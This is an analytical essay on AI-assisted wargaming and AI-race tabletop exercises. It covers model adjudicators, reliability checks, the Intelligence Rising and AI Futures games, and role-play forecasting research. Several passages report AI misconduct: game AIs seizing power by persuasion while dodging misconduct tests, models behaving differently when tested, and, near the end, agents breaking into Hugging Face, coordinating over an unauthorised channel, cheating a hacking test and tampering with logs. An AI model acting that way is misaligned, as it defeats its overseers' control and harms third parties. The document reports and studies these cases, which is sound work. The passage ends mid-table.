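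Models make up plausible facts. In the Arctic game, ChatGPT based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a 1974 convention on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied gas, which Poland doesn't buy. The gas offer got through even though a gamemaster was checking the model's moves for obvious errors. Brennan and colleagues consider invention an advantage in a wargame, because the model has to supply details about countries that don't exist. That works for imaginary countries, but in a game about real ones, a false claim about a treaty can lead players to the wrong conclusion about what the law allows.

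The results can depend on details that have nothing to do with the crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models a fixed history of nine rounds and let them decide only the tenth, so any difference could come only from the prompt or from chance. When the English prompt told one model to reason in Japanese, its rate of nuclear launches fell from 93 to 37 per cent. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

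When one model plays several roles, they may also all express the same opinion. In a trial before the Snow Globe game, the organisers gave each participant a personalised assistant and were surprised by how alike the assistants were. The small model behind them, Mistral 7B, often favoured negotiation even when its assigned character should have opposed it. If one model plays twelve ministers, an organiser could easily mistake their agreement for a real consensus.

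The reasons in the log can be misleading too. Wolfe found that ChatGPT's explanations tended to describe what a move achieved instead of why it was better than the alternatives, which left the players unable to interpret Russia's intentions. She recommends making the model list the options it rejected, which would give reviewers more to examine, although a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

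A model may behave differently when the game looks like a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) addresses this problem. Organisers know that human players are aware the war isn't real, but they may not know whether a model is. They can run the same crisis once as an explicit exercise and once as a request for advice, and compare the answers.

People who find the tools useful reply that human games have faults too. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that traditional games are expensive and tend to drift towards the worst case, because the opening scenario already has China committed to war and American forces out of position. An organiser with cheap model players can try out twenty openings before choosing one for people to play. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* points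 out that games run by ordinary software also have limits, since instructors can change the scenarios only within fixed bounds and often can't see how the program decides results.

Armed forces are now testing the tools. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first experiment with an AI-enabled wargame, held in November 2025 to see whether people and AI can work together in its training and planning. The US Naval War College has since held its first conference on AI in wargaming, according to Wargaming Weekly's *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (2026).

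The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because supporters mostly describe uses in training and preparation, where a bad answer does little harm. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) sensibly matches the checks required to the kind of claim being made. An exploratory finding needs checks on the wording, the random seed and the choice of model. A causal claim also needs plausible alternative designs, and a policy claim needs wider coverage and more precision still. By that standard, the official who plays alone to find holes in her metering scheme needs only the basic checks. To tell Parliament that the scheme will catch nine companies in ten, she would need far more than a hundred runs of one game.

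### Models as adjudicators

A model that adjudicates has even more influence than one that plays. Downes-Martin argues that the adjudicator is the dominant player, and this applies to software as well. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) uses this argument to ask which established wargaming practices would make AI judges more reliable. Epstein is a researcher at Monash University and the Long Game Project, which runs exercises of this kind.

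Epstein took 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For each action, a player had stated the odds of success and listed arguments for and against. Under the rules, the odds set a target for a twenty-sided die, and the arguments adjusted the roll. Epstein then had models judge the same actions again using the original die rolls, so any change in outcome had to come from the adjudicator.

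In one case, a player estimated that an action had a 60 per cent chance of success, and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and 2 was added to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set its own target, it chose 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

Epstein compared this free judgement with a method in which the model starts from the rulebook's target and may adjust the result within limits, giving its reasons. He also had each model judge everything again to see how often it reversed itself:

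| Adjudicator | Outcomes that changed on a second run, starting from the rulebook | Outcomes that changed on a second run, judging freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Each game had 42 actions, so having Opus judge a game freely a second time would change six or seven outcomes, compared with about one if it started from the rulebook. In a live game, the players would respond to each changed outcome, and the two stories would soon have little in common. The share of outcomes that changed was only about three percentage points higher when Gemini replaced Opus than when the same model ran twice, and with so few games that difference could be chance. Both models were among the best available in September 2026 and newer ones have already overtaken them, but organisers using any model will still have to choose between letting it judge freely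 and having it start from the rulebook.

A panel of four models from different developers didn't solve the problem. It reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Successes rose by only eight overall, so an organiser who checked only the success rate would have seen little change. The spread of the panel's ratings also didn't indicate which rulings were fragile.

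This matters most when a conclusion depends on a few rulings. One of the exercise's four published findings rested on 15 rulings, and every repeat changed how often the finding appeared. Epstein recommends publishing how many rulings each conclusion depends on, which takes no extra effort and would improve reports on human games too. He suggests letting the adjudicator answer "not sure" and having someone who didn't write the rules audit the log of rulings. He also proposes demonstrating before play that the players can reach a different ending, so that nobody reports an outcome the software forced as the players' choice.

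Epstein measured how stable the rulings were, but not whether they were right. A rulebook is perfectly stable, but Epstein's starts from the player's own estimate of an action's chance of success. Players' estimates averaged 58 per cent, and the rulebook's adjustments raised this to 74 per cent. A player who exaggerates the estimate and lists plenty of favourable arguments will do well every time. The players' moves came from a fixed script, so the experiment doesn't show how people would exploit such a rule once they noticed it.

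For most exercises, a reasonable compromise is to let a model apply written rules to routine actions, with limited room to adjust them, and to have people decide the outcomes of the few actions that could change the ending.

### Checks before using the results

**Rewording the prompt tests whether a result depends on the wording.** The official with the metering scheme could write five versions of the company's role that contain the same facts, and run each one twenty times. If the company escapes detection in 18 runs under one version and 6 under another, the wording has decided the result. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a set of test questions about nuclear crises, varies the framing of otherwise identical scenarios, repeats its runs and shuffles the order of the answers. Designers of any game with a list of moves could do the same.

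Running a single prompt more times doesn't show how much the results depend on the model or the wording. If 60 per cent of 300 runs end in escalation, the usual margin of error is about 5 or 6 percentage points, but that covers only random variation between runs of one model with one wording. The instruction to reason in Japanese moved a result by 56 points.

Organisers should repeat the game with a model from another developer, first as the player and then as the adjudicator. If they change both at once, they can't tell which one made a difference. They should also record the exact model version and the date, because companies update their models, and a model with the same name may behave differently a few weeks later.

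Language models could replay a game that people have already played. RAND's Robot Insurgency would suit this because four human groups have played it. The organisers would give its briefings to groups of models and compare the full range of their advice with the human groups' advice, not just the average. Only one human group realised that the rogue AI had probably compromised the telephones. If every group of models notices the compromised telephones, models may be better than people at spotting such problems, or they may have learned the answer from RAND's published report. An unpublished game is therefore a better test, though changing the names and details of a published one helps a little.

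Models that always agree with one another would fail this check even if their advice was sensible, because a government needs to know about disagreements like the one in Two Moonshots before it acts.

Organisers can check a model adjudicator by having two people who know the subject each decide 40 of the same questions without seeing the model's rulings. The sample should include every ruling on which the main conclusion depends, with the rest drawn at random. If both people disagree with a ruling that decided the ending, the organisers should replay the game from that point with the opposite result. If the two people disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with the model, there is no agreed answer to compare its rulings against, and the organisers should report how the game would have gone either way.

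## What the games show about strategy and power

Most of the evidence on how people play an AI race comes from Intelligence Rising. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew on 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024, to describe what players did repeatedly. Other exercises have been run far fewer times, but they give players very different roles, such as a cautious Chinese government, an animal charity, or a general whose president wants to send troops against protesters. Comparing the exercises helps separate what people tend to do from what the rules of one game reward.

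### How 43 games became a list of patterns

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups played the other 38, usually with 8 to 12 people. These groups included seven university courses, seven think tanks or other non-profits, four AI companies and two insurers, but the published breakdown has no category for governments. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players worked on AI or its governance, or were training to do so.

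The records of the games are incomplete. The designers encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recounting its events and ranking eleven themes such as espionage and military threats, but forms exist for only 17 games. Facilitators also wrote client reports on about a quarter of the games. At least 15 or so games had neither a form nor a report, and for those the facilitators had only their memories, which were up to four years old.

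Alexander Saeri, a co-author who hadn't facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then separately answered three questions: what policymakers need to know, which storylines recurred, and how their own views had changed. Afterwards they worked together to sort the answers into groups. Starting separately was sensible, but the three had been sharing lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three strangers would be. The facilitators also mostly use phrases like "most games" and "quite a few games" to describe how common a pattern was.

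A facilitator's account of a game can miss important events, as happened with one online game, probably among the 43. Gruetzemacher, who led it, and three of the five players wrote about it soon afterwards. The United States had persuaded the others to sign a "Singapore Agreement" to stop most research on more capable AI. In Gruetzemacher's account, Alphabet broke the agreement on its own by pursuing AGI, surprising everyone. The American and Alphabet players recalled that the American team had first secretly allowed Alphabet to break it by researching cyber weapons, because China was close to winning through its lead in cyber power. Alphabet then went further than the Americans had agreed. Someone who read only Gruetzemacher's account would probably blame Alphabet's dishonesty, but by the players' accounts the United States also undermined its own agreement.

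### What players kept doing

**The four teams usually became two national blocs.** The players running China and its technology company spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, though the facilitator had presented them as separate teams. American companies usually sided with the US government too, but they wanted something in return, such as lenient regulation, and deceived their government far more often than Chinese companies did. The choice of teams encourages these blocs, because in a game with one American company and one Chinese company, each company's obvious ally is its own government. The mostly Western players also brought their own ideas about China to the game.

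**American companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy their AI.** Late in the game, governments tried to bring the companies under control. China usually nationalised its company. The American team more often formed a partnership in which the state provided military protection and the company decided on deployment. By then the companies could match or exceed the government's research capacity and spare cash. The rules partly explain the difference, because they require an extra check before the American government can nationalise a company, but they don't require the government to let the company decide on deployment.

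Players often resisted a more extreme storyline, in which one company becomes rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that players may find this hard to imagine, and point to the power of the East India Company in the eighteenth century. Or the players may have been right about how markets work. Either way, the rarity of this ending in the games is poor evidence that it couldn't happen.

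**Theft of AI models or research secrets between teams was among the most common events in the game.** One bloc often led in AI while the other led in hacking, so a team could do well for hours and then lose its work in the last turn. Even allies who pooled their defences could lose to a lucky roll. The rules encourage theft, since cyber power has its own score and one successful action can capture the results of several turns. But wherever stealing a model is much cheaper than building one, a company gains little from a lead it can't protect.

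**Companies promoted safety but put most of their research into more powerful AI.** Their players spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was. Near the end, they hurried to catch up on it or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost all games, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team chose to wait, although many players worried about AI risk in real life.

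The rules allowed players to wait, so this finding depends more on their choices than most of the other findings do. But waiting gave rivals time to finish first, and after four hours people want to see the final dice roll. The Singapore game seems to be an exception. Once China had defeated its rivals, its player chose to spend years checking the AI before deploying it fully. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that competition made the other teams hurry.

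Several teams often reached transformative AI on the same turn. Long turns and dice odds that favored success are enough to explain these ties. Some of them began when a team or the facilitator made a breakthrough public and several companies rushed to use it.

**In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind tried to stop the leader by force**, usually with cyberattacks, sometimes with troops, and in a few games with nuclear weapons. In around a third of the most recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories because it needed computing power. Military conflict never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed researchers and gave the survivors a reason to deploy whatever they had.

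Even very careful safety work didn't prevent these attacks, because the losing side feared living under its rival's values. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that rivals need to agree in advance that each will keep its own system of government, whoever builds the AI first. They have become more willing to accept a Chinese victory on those terms.

Under the rules, a team that is about to lose risks little by launching such an attack because it has nothing left to protect, whereas a real government would still have a population to protect. Facilitators can also contribute to escalation. In the Singapore game, China's player had planned only anonymous cyberattacks on Alphabet until Gruetzemacher mentioned privately that other countries would condone military force. China then attacked Alphabet's headquarters, and the American president responded with nuclear weapons.

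**Agreements were rare and fragile.** Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build transformative AI jointly, and at least one party with a large research capacity usually broke the agreements that were made. Those drafted in a hurry near the end of a game did worst. Agreements did best when there was trust built over years, serious inspections and governments that controlled their companies. Nationalisation helps because fewer independent parties can cheat, but it would not have saved the Singapore Agreement because the American government itself wanted to cheat. The facilitator may also encourage cheating by asking each party in secret whether it will comply.

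**American elections disrupted long-term plans.** Gruetzemacher told Axios that races are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". A switch from a Democratic to a Republican president often ended earlier agreements, though players portrayed Republican presidents in very different ways. China behaved more consistently and took safety at least as seriously as the United States did. But the American team has to roll for an election every two turns, while the Chinese team faces no similar risk. Organisers could make the comparison fairer by adding a roll for a succession crisis in Beijing.

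### Two pauses in the AI Futures exercise

*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on decisions by the American and Chinese governments and a few other groups. The AI Futures Project's exercise lets players look for other endings. The AI becomes more capable every round, and in Adler's game this includes getting better at training the next AI.

One player took part in two of these games with opposite outcomes. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and it also refused to accept American domination. The other players acted as they thought the real organisations would. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

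The player attributed the difference to leverage. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, so it could expect to win the race without a deal. China had little to offer the United States, and couldn't even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal.

Suppose American leaders value a world led by their own AI at 100, sharing control with China at 50, and a takeover by AI at 0. If they think the risk of a takeover is 20 per cent, racing is worth 80 and they refuse to share. If they think the risk is 60 per cent, racing is worth only 40 and they accept. China expects to lose the race either way, so it will accept almost any share. The country that is behind can therefore get a pause by convincing the leading country that the risk is high, by catching up, or by making the race more dangerous for its rival.

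Two games can't establish this. In the first game, the country with the most computing power was also the worried one, so the result may have depended on its worry, its power or both. The AI's goals also came from a random draw, and different goals could have changed either ending. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and one of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal. A better comparison would use four versions of the game, with both governments worried, neither worried, or each worried alone, and the same AI goals and starting date each time.

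In the second game, the AIs gained much of their power by persuasion. Everyone important needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs exploited quarrels between humans. An AI that obeyed its written rules could still influence the people who wrote them and get its own values into the next version. The American companies missed the problem because they tested mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI avoided. The player doubted that real AIs would be so persuasive, and in a game the organisers have to decide how persuasive the AIs are.

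Two other game events are relevant to who holds power. During a struggle inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. Later, missiles destroyed many data centres, which made Taiwan's chip factories more important. If a month of Taiwanese production equals 2 per cent of the world's computing power, it would equal 8 per cent of what remained after an attack destroyed three-quarters.

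An AI may also have its own reasons to slow down. In another tabletop exercise, the misaligned AIs refused to build a superintelligence because they doubted they could control it.

### A game for people with little power

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to find out whether their strategies would survive rapid progress in AI. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the three-hour game they played, which the organisation adapted from the AI Futures exercise. Most AI exercises cast players as governments or leading companies. Over this game's four rounds, participants played governments and AI companies, but also meat producers, funders, journalists and campaigners.

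The scenario began in January 2029, with China promoting an AI system for raising caged chickens at home and in Africa. Campaigners ran huge protests against it in several African regions, but the chicken was cheap and people kept buying it. The European Union had more success when it blocked the chicken under its regulations, because China then offered a cage-free version to get into the market. Unlike the campaigners, who were asking for a favour, the EU controlled something China wanted.

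The vegan employees of an AI company also had leverage because they could withhold their labor. They went on strike over the use of the company's technology in farming, and at first they succeeded. Then American companies achieved AGI, which made the strikers replaceable, and the government ordered the company to fire them.

In play, some animal campaigners gained from the AI boom because sympathetic employees of AI companies became rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. But the American government revoked or froze the tax status of some groups, and major funders stopped supporting animal rights organisations. The movement needed an early coalition between welfare and rights groups to get through this. Whenever war or rising prices threatened, governments focused on food supplies and stopped listening to arguments about animals.

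Nineteen people from one movement can't show how a real American or Chinese government would treat that movement. One participant admitted that the animal groups were "woefully underprepared", so a team with a strategy might have done better. Sentient Futures reports that every run ended with escalation between the United States and China, but all the runs came from the same exercise, so this is weak evidence that the world is heading for war. The organisers said they would make players spend more of their actions on animals next time.

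The strike is the most interesting result because its logic doesn't depend on animals. Employees can restrain a company only while it needs them, and the same is true of officials who might restrain a government.

### Power inside a country

In May and June 2024, the Brennan Center for Justice, a think tank at New York University's law school, ran five exercises, none of them about AI, on how far officials and citizens could restrain an authoritarian president. *The Democracy Futures Project* lists former cabinet members, governors, generals, members of Congress and activists among the 175 participants. The exercises dealt with what happens when a leader's own subordinates object, a question that most AI games leave out.

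About 35 people played in each six-hour game. A Red team worked for the president, a Blue team opposed him, and other players belonged to neither side. The people who played the president were all Republicans or former Republicans, and they based their moves on Donald Trump's public promises. Ed McGrady, co-author of *Why Wargaming Works*, controlled the games.

In the Brennan Center's *How to Harden Our Defenses Against an Authoritarian President* (2024), Barton Gellman describes a game he helped organise, set on Inauguration Day. The president wanted to use the military to clear protesters from the streets. A judge dismissed a legal challenge. The House of Representatives tried to cut off the money, but the attorney general found another source. The president fired the country's top general for asking what exactly the mission was and when soldiers could use force. He also fired a general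 who warned that mobilising the whole National Guard would use up about half the forces set aside for foreign emergencies.

These objections still had some effect. The president gave up his plan to call out the Guard in every state, and the final orders weren't illegal on their face. Soldiers did go into the streets, and a roll of two twenty-sided dice determined that there was little bloodshed.

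In two of the five games, Red acted on so many fronts at once that it overwhelmed Blue. Lawsuits were often too slow, and nobody had a good way to respond to a president who ignored a court order. Even experienced players faced questions they had never considered, such as whether city police could stop federal marshals from rounding people up. Gellman concludes that a president who cares little about the law has a structural advantage over opponents who obey it. He recommends asking officials and executives to promise in advance what lawful action they will take if the president crosses a particular line.

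The players' politics may have affected these results. Galen, in *America's Dark Future*, says he played one of Trump's "ideological freaks". *Here's How President Trump Would Run Roughshod Over Our Democracy*, another participant's article in The New Republic, mainly concludes that the Democrats had to win the election, on which the Brennan Center took no position. Players who think so badly of the officials they portray may make them more ruthless or more competent than they really are. Galen later wrote that too much of what the players had learned was coming true, but Red's moves came from promises that Trump then had the power to keep, which makes the match less impressive.

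Gellman also says that such a president would be unlikely to find enough people who were both loyal and experienced to fill the thousands of posts needed to carry out his plans. AI could remove this limit. If it could do the work of prosecutors, intelligence analysts and staff officers, a president could fire everyone who objected and lose very little, as the AI company did when it fired the strikers in Warsaw.

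There seems to be no published account of an exercise in which people played out an AI-assisted seizure of power. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* only recommends preparing for a possible coup inside such a project. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a collection of crisis scenarios, has a category for concentrations of power. Its scenarios vary in whether anyone intends the outcome, whether the actor is entitled to use the AI that way, and whether a human has to approve the decisive action.

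Organisers could start by running two versions of the Inauguration Day game. In one, the president's orders would pass through generals and lawyers, as they did in 2024. In the other, he would also have an AI system that drafts orders, manages supplies and controls surveillance drones. Note-takers would record each point where someone could refuse, and how long each refusal delayed the president. If the generals' questions no longer slowed him in the second version, the players could discuss which decisions the law should reserve for people.

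### Do race games produce races?

A sceptic could say that most of these results come from the games' design and the players' existing beliefs. Intelligence Rising's rules reward racing, and the AI Futures exercise starts with the race well under way. Many of the players already believed that AI races are likely and dangerous. Games also encourage people to act even when a real leader might wait, a strong bias towards action that League and Dawson say "runs contrary to reality".

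One of the American players in the Singapore game described this pressure. The player realised that another team winning would be better than everyone losing, but kept competing, partly because the game was supposed to be fun and competitive. Afterwards, the player wished the rules had included a way for everyone to win together.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that their rules and rulings shaped the stories, but argue that powerful people will be tempted to see AI as a race anyway, because the winner could gain so much money and control. They also point out that players can attempt almost anything, and that players managed to cooperate in a handful of games. They would like other teams to build their own games so that people can compare the results.

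That is a reasonable defence of making a game about a race, since real companies are competing to build more capable AI. But because the game was designed around a race, the number of races in the 43 games is almost no evidence of how likely a real one is. The game is better evidence of what people do in a race, as long as the rules leave them a real choice. Players could have waited before deploying dangerous AI, so their refusal to wait is worth studying. They had much less control over whether several companies finished in the same two-year turn.

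The American-led pause shows that a game about an AI race can end without a race. However, the organisers had made the American government unusually cautious and competent, which encouraged cooperation much as the rules of Intelligence Rising encourage competition. The goals assigned to League and Dawson's language models also seemed to matter, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of human games in which only the goals changed.

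### Choices that recur across different games

Until someone makes that comparison, the best available check is whether the same choice appears in games with different rules. Three choices do:

| Choice | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures exercise | Other exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the leading side give up some of its lead for an agreement? | Seldom, and usually somebody cheats | It did when the United States was worried, but not when only China was | In RAND's Two Moonshots, players more worried about safety were willing to |
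| Who controls the AI, the state or the company? | American companies often kept the final decision | Access to the computers and the system prompt became important | RAND's players depended on companies for technical knowledge |
| Will anyone attack or restrict a rival's computing power? | In quite a few games | Missiles destroyed data centres | In Warsaw, the United States tightened chip controls and China prepared for war |

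The evidence is strongest for the first choice. Predd and colleagues ran an exercise with no opposing team, no dice and no way to win, but the answer there also depended on how worried the players were. A government that wants a pause should therefore try to find out what officials in the leading country believe about the danger, and it can start doing so without a game.

The choice about who controls the AI also comes up in games with quite different rules. The US government may own part of a company and still have to ask the company's engineers what the AI can do. Organisers can explore this by giving the government formal control at the start and putting everyone who understands the system on another team.

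The evidence on attacks is weaker because Warsaw borrowed its rules from the AI Futures exercise and Intelligence Rising gives losing teams little reason to hold back. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, who were not in a race, were more cautious about treating China as an enemy. A race game could test whether that caution would last by having the losing team continue to govern its country after its rival builds the AI.

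## How well games forecast decisions and teach players

Even when players make the same choice in several AI games, real leaders may choose differently. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher then at Victoria University of Wellington, ran the most direct test of whether role-players decide as the real parties do. None of the conflicts he used involved AI, but he knew how each had ended, so he could count how often the players' decisions matched the real ones.

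*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) begins with a role-play at Contact Energy, an electricity company. In 1999 New Zealand's government split its state-owned power generator into three competing companies. Contact wanted to know how the new market would behave, so its executives played the managers of the generating companies in a series of simulated trades. The results differed so much from the executives' beliefs about the market that the executives ignored them. One manager said afterwards that the role-play had predicted the future, "as we were to find out to our cost".

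### Green's experiments

Green gave each participant a description of a real conflict and a list of possible decisions, usually three to six. One group, mostly students, read the description and ticked the decision they thought most likely, a method Green called "unaided judgement". Experts in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, did the same, knowing that he was testing their field. The role-players, also mostly students, played the people in the conflict and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted each group's decision as its forecast.

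In one conflict, nurses went on strike because their hospital offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Two students played the management, two played the union and one played a mediator, whom the two sides had to call in if they hadn't agreed after half an hour. Of 22 groups, 18 chose the settlement that the real parties had reached.

Across six conflicts, the role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided judges 28 per cent. Picking at random would have been right 27 per cent of the time. The game theorists beat the role-players in only one conflict, about a drug company's board, in which nobody played the other side. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) left that case out and added three new ones. The table gives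 the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer wants to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
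| Steel managers disagree over a new plant | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| **Average** | **28** | **31** | **31** | **62** |

The role-players did best in all eight. If they had been no better than the game theorists, the chance of beating them all eight times would have been 1 in 256. Few people expected this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his collaborator Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate each method would be. The typical guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-players.

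A single group of role-players was still wrong 38 per cent of the time. The most common decision among all the groups was right in seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists. An organiser who runs a game only once doesn't get this benefit. Green estimated in 2002 that ten role-plays of one conflict would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to write the description before anybody plays.

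Interaction between players seems to matter more than trying to see things from someone else's side. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to think carefully about each party's position before forecasting, without acting it out. This didn't improve their accuracy, whereas groups of novices who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. The people who only thought about the roles included 27 naval postgraduate students, whom Green and Armstrong count as experts. An analyst working out alone how Beijing would respond to a chip embargo is in much the same position.

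### Objections to the experiments

Several commentators suspected that Green had picked conflicts that didn't suit game theory, so he chose the three new cases to match the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to predict in their own publications. The game theorists improved to 39 per cent on these, but the role-players scored 63 per cent. This answers the complaint about game theory well, but it doesn't show that the eight conflicts are typical, and Green accepts that he may have favoured cases with plenty of information available.

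Another worry is that students know little about running a union or a country. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, replies that this should have helped the game theorists, who had volunteered and would see their names in print, while many of the students were a captive audience. Green also ran the nurses' strike game with two groups of professionals, including union negotiators and mediators. Neither group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, though both then named the real settlement as the likely one. Two groups are too few to compare with the students, but they suggest that experienced people bargain more slowly than a short game allows.

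The lists of outcomes are a more serious problem. Green admits that for six of the eight conflicts, the list was compiled after the conflict ended, so it always included the actual outcome. The role-players also knew before they began that they would have to match their decision to one of the options. To check whether the scoring was too strict, Green had five people rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. The role-players' choices averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random choices 4.1. The result therefore doesn't depend on counting only exact matches, but the ratings can't show how players would do without a list. That matters for games about AGI, where nobody can be sure that a list includes what will really happen.

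The economist Bolton objected that whoever designs a role-play already needs to understand the conflict, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a summary of a commentary by the researcher G. Wright. Bolton meant that designers need game theory, which is doubtful, but they do have to decide who takes part and what each person wants. A designer who knows how the conflict ended could give hints unintentionally. Green got informed people to review his descriptions, which guards against mistakes more than against hints. The best remedy is to use unresolved conflicts, as Green recommends.

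It is also unclear how much game theory the game theorists used. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and Green found no evidence that they built formal models. He compared role-play with the quick opinions of clever people, which is what a minister would usually get. Green (2003) also reports, in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, that experts in conflicts were right about a third of the time using their own judgement, and 45 per cent of the time when they listed similar past conflicts and compared them systematically. This second method is less accurate than role-play but needs only one person.

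Nearly all of this evidence comes from Green and Armstrong. Armstrong supplied the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts. With the editor's permission, he also promised Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with reviewers' concerns. In his reply to the commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green invited supporters of game theory to repeat the study, which Armstrong also wanted. The 62 per cent figure deserves some caution until sceptics have done so.

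Even if the figure is accurate, it applies only to disputes with a few known parties and a decision due soon. It would cover a regulator's dispute with an AI company over access to the company's records, but not a ten-year AI race, because each decision in the race depends on the ones before it. If players had a 62 per cent chance of getting each of five successive decisions right, they would get the whole sequence right only 9 per cent of the time.

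### The SIGMA games on Vietnam

The most famous forecast from a political game concerns the Vietnam War. Between 1962 and 1967 the Pentagon ran a series of games called SIGMA, each of which took almost 1,000 hours of work. The April 1964 game had three teams of about fifteen players, and its umpires ruled freely, according to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Final Report*. Its subject was whether the United States could save South Vietnam by bombing the North.

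*The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, by Ford, a CIA officer who was present, describes the result. The American team included firm believers in air power. By the end of the game, North Vietnam had suffered heavy bombing and was still stepping up its attacks on the South. The Americans could either expand the war, and perhaps draw in China, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously said that someone had rigged the game.

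Senior officials played another version later that year, with much the same result. Kempster (1985) recounts in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* that a team under General Earle Wheeler played North Vietnam and answered the bombing by sending more troops south. The game ended with the Americans still bombing and the South worse off than ever. A few months later the United States began the real bombing campaign, and North Vietnam responded much as Wheeler's team had.

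This was an impressive forecast. Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, stress that the games kept leading to the same conclusion even though the players, rules and scenarios changed. But it's less clear that playing a game produced the insight. In early 1964 a small group of officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA studied the same question for about two weeks without a game. They also concluded that bombing wouldn't work, because the North's leaders cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about their factories.

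LeMay's complaint also deserves more respect than it usually gets. When umpires rule freely, they decide how much bombing a country can take. The umpires in his game happened to be right, probably because they understood North Vietnam better than he did, but a player couldn't have known that from the moves alone. Wheeler's refusal to give in is better evidence because a player chose it.

The Hoover Institution praises the games too highly when it says they correctly predicted the dates on which America would start bombing and land Marines at Da Nang. Many of the players worked for the government that was planning the campaign. Ford notes that officials at a White House meeting had already agreed by early September 1964 that air attacks would probably begin early in 1965. Players who predicted the timing of their own government's plans were not forecasting in the same way as when they predicted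 an enemy's response.

### Counting the misses

Failed forecasts rarely become famous, so a record that includes them is useful. In Green's case of the Dutch artists, the government gave in to the artists' demands. Only 4 of the 14 groups of student role-players reached that decision. Nine others chose one of two similar decisions, and one group was far off. Most of the students apparently couldn't imagine the government giving in so completely.

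Student role-players were right four times in five about the nurses but wrong more than two times in three about the artists, using the same method. Either result alone would mislead readers about the method's accuracy, which they can judge only because Green published all eight results.

Nobody has checked the predictions from a random sample of the hundreds of political games run since the 1950s. Suppose 200 games each produced five striking predictions, and each prediction had a 5 per cent chance of coming true by luck. About 50 would come true, so even a long list of correct predictions would not show that wargames have foresight. To judge the record fairly, a historian would have to write down the predictions in a random sample of old reports before checking whether any came true.

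### Robot Insurgency and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a little over a year after RAND first ran its scenario about rogue AI agents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the agents had done and why. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

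Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that AI agents taking a test of their hacking skills found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

| In RAND's scenario | In July 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
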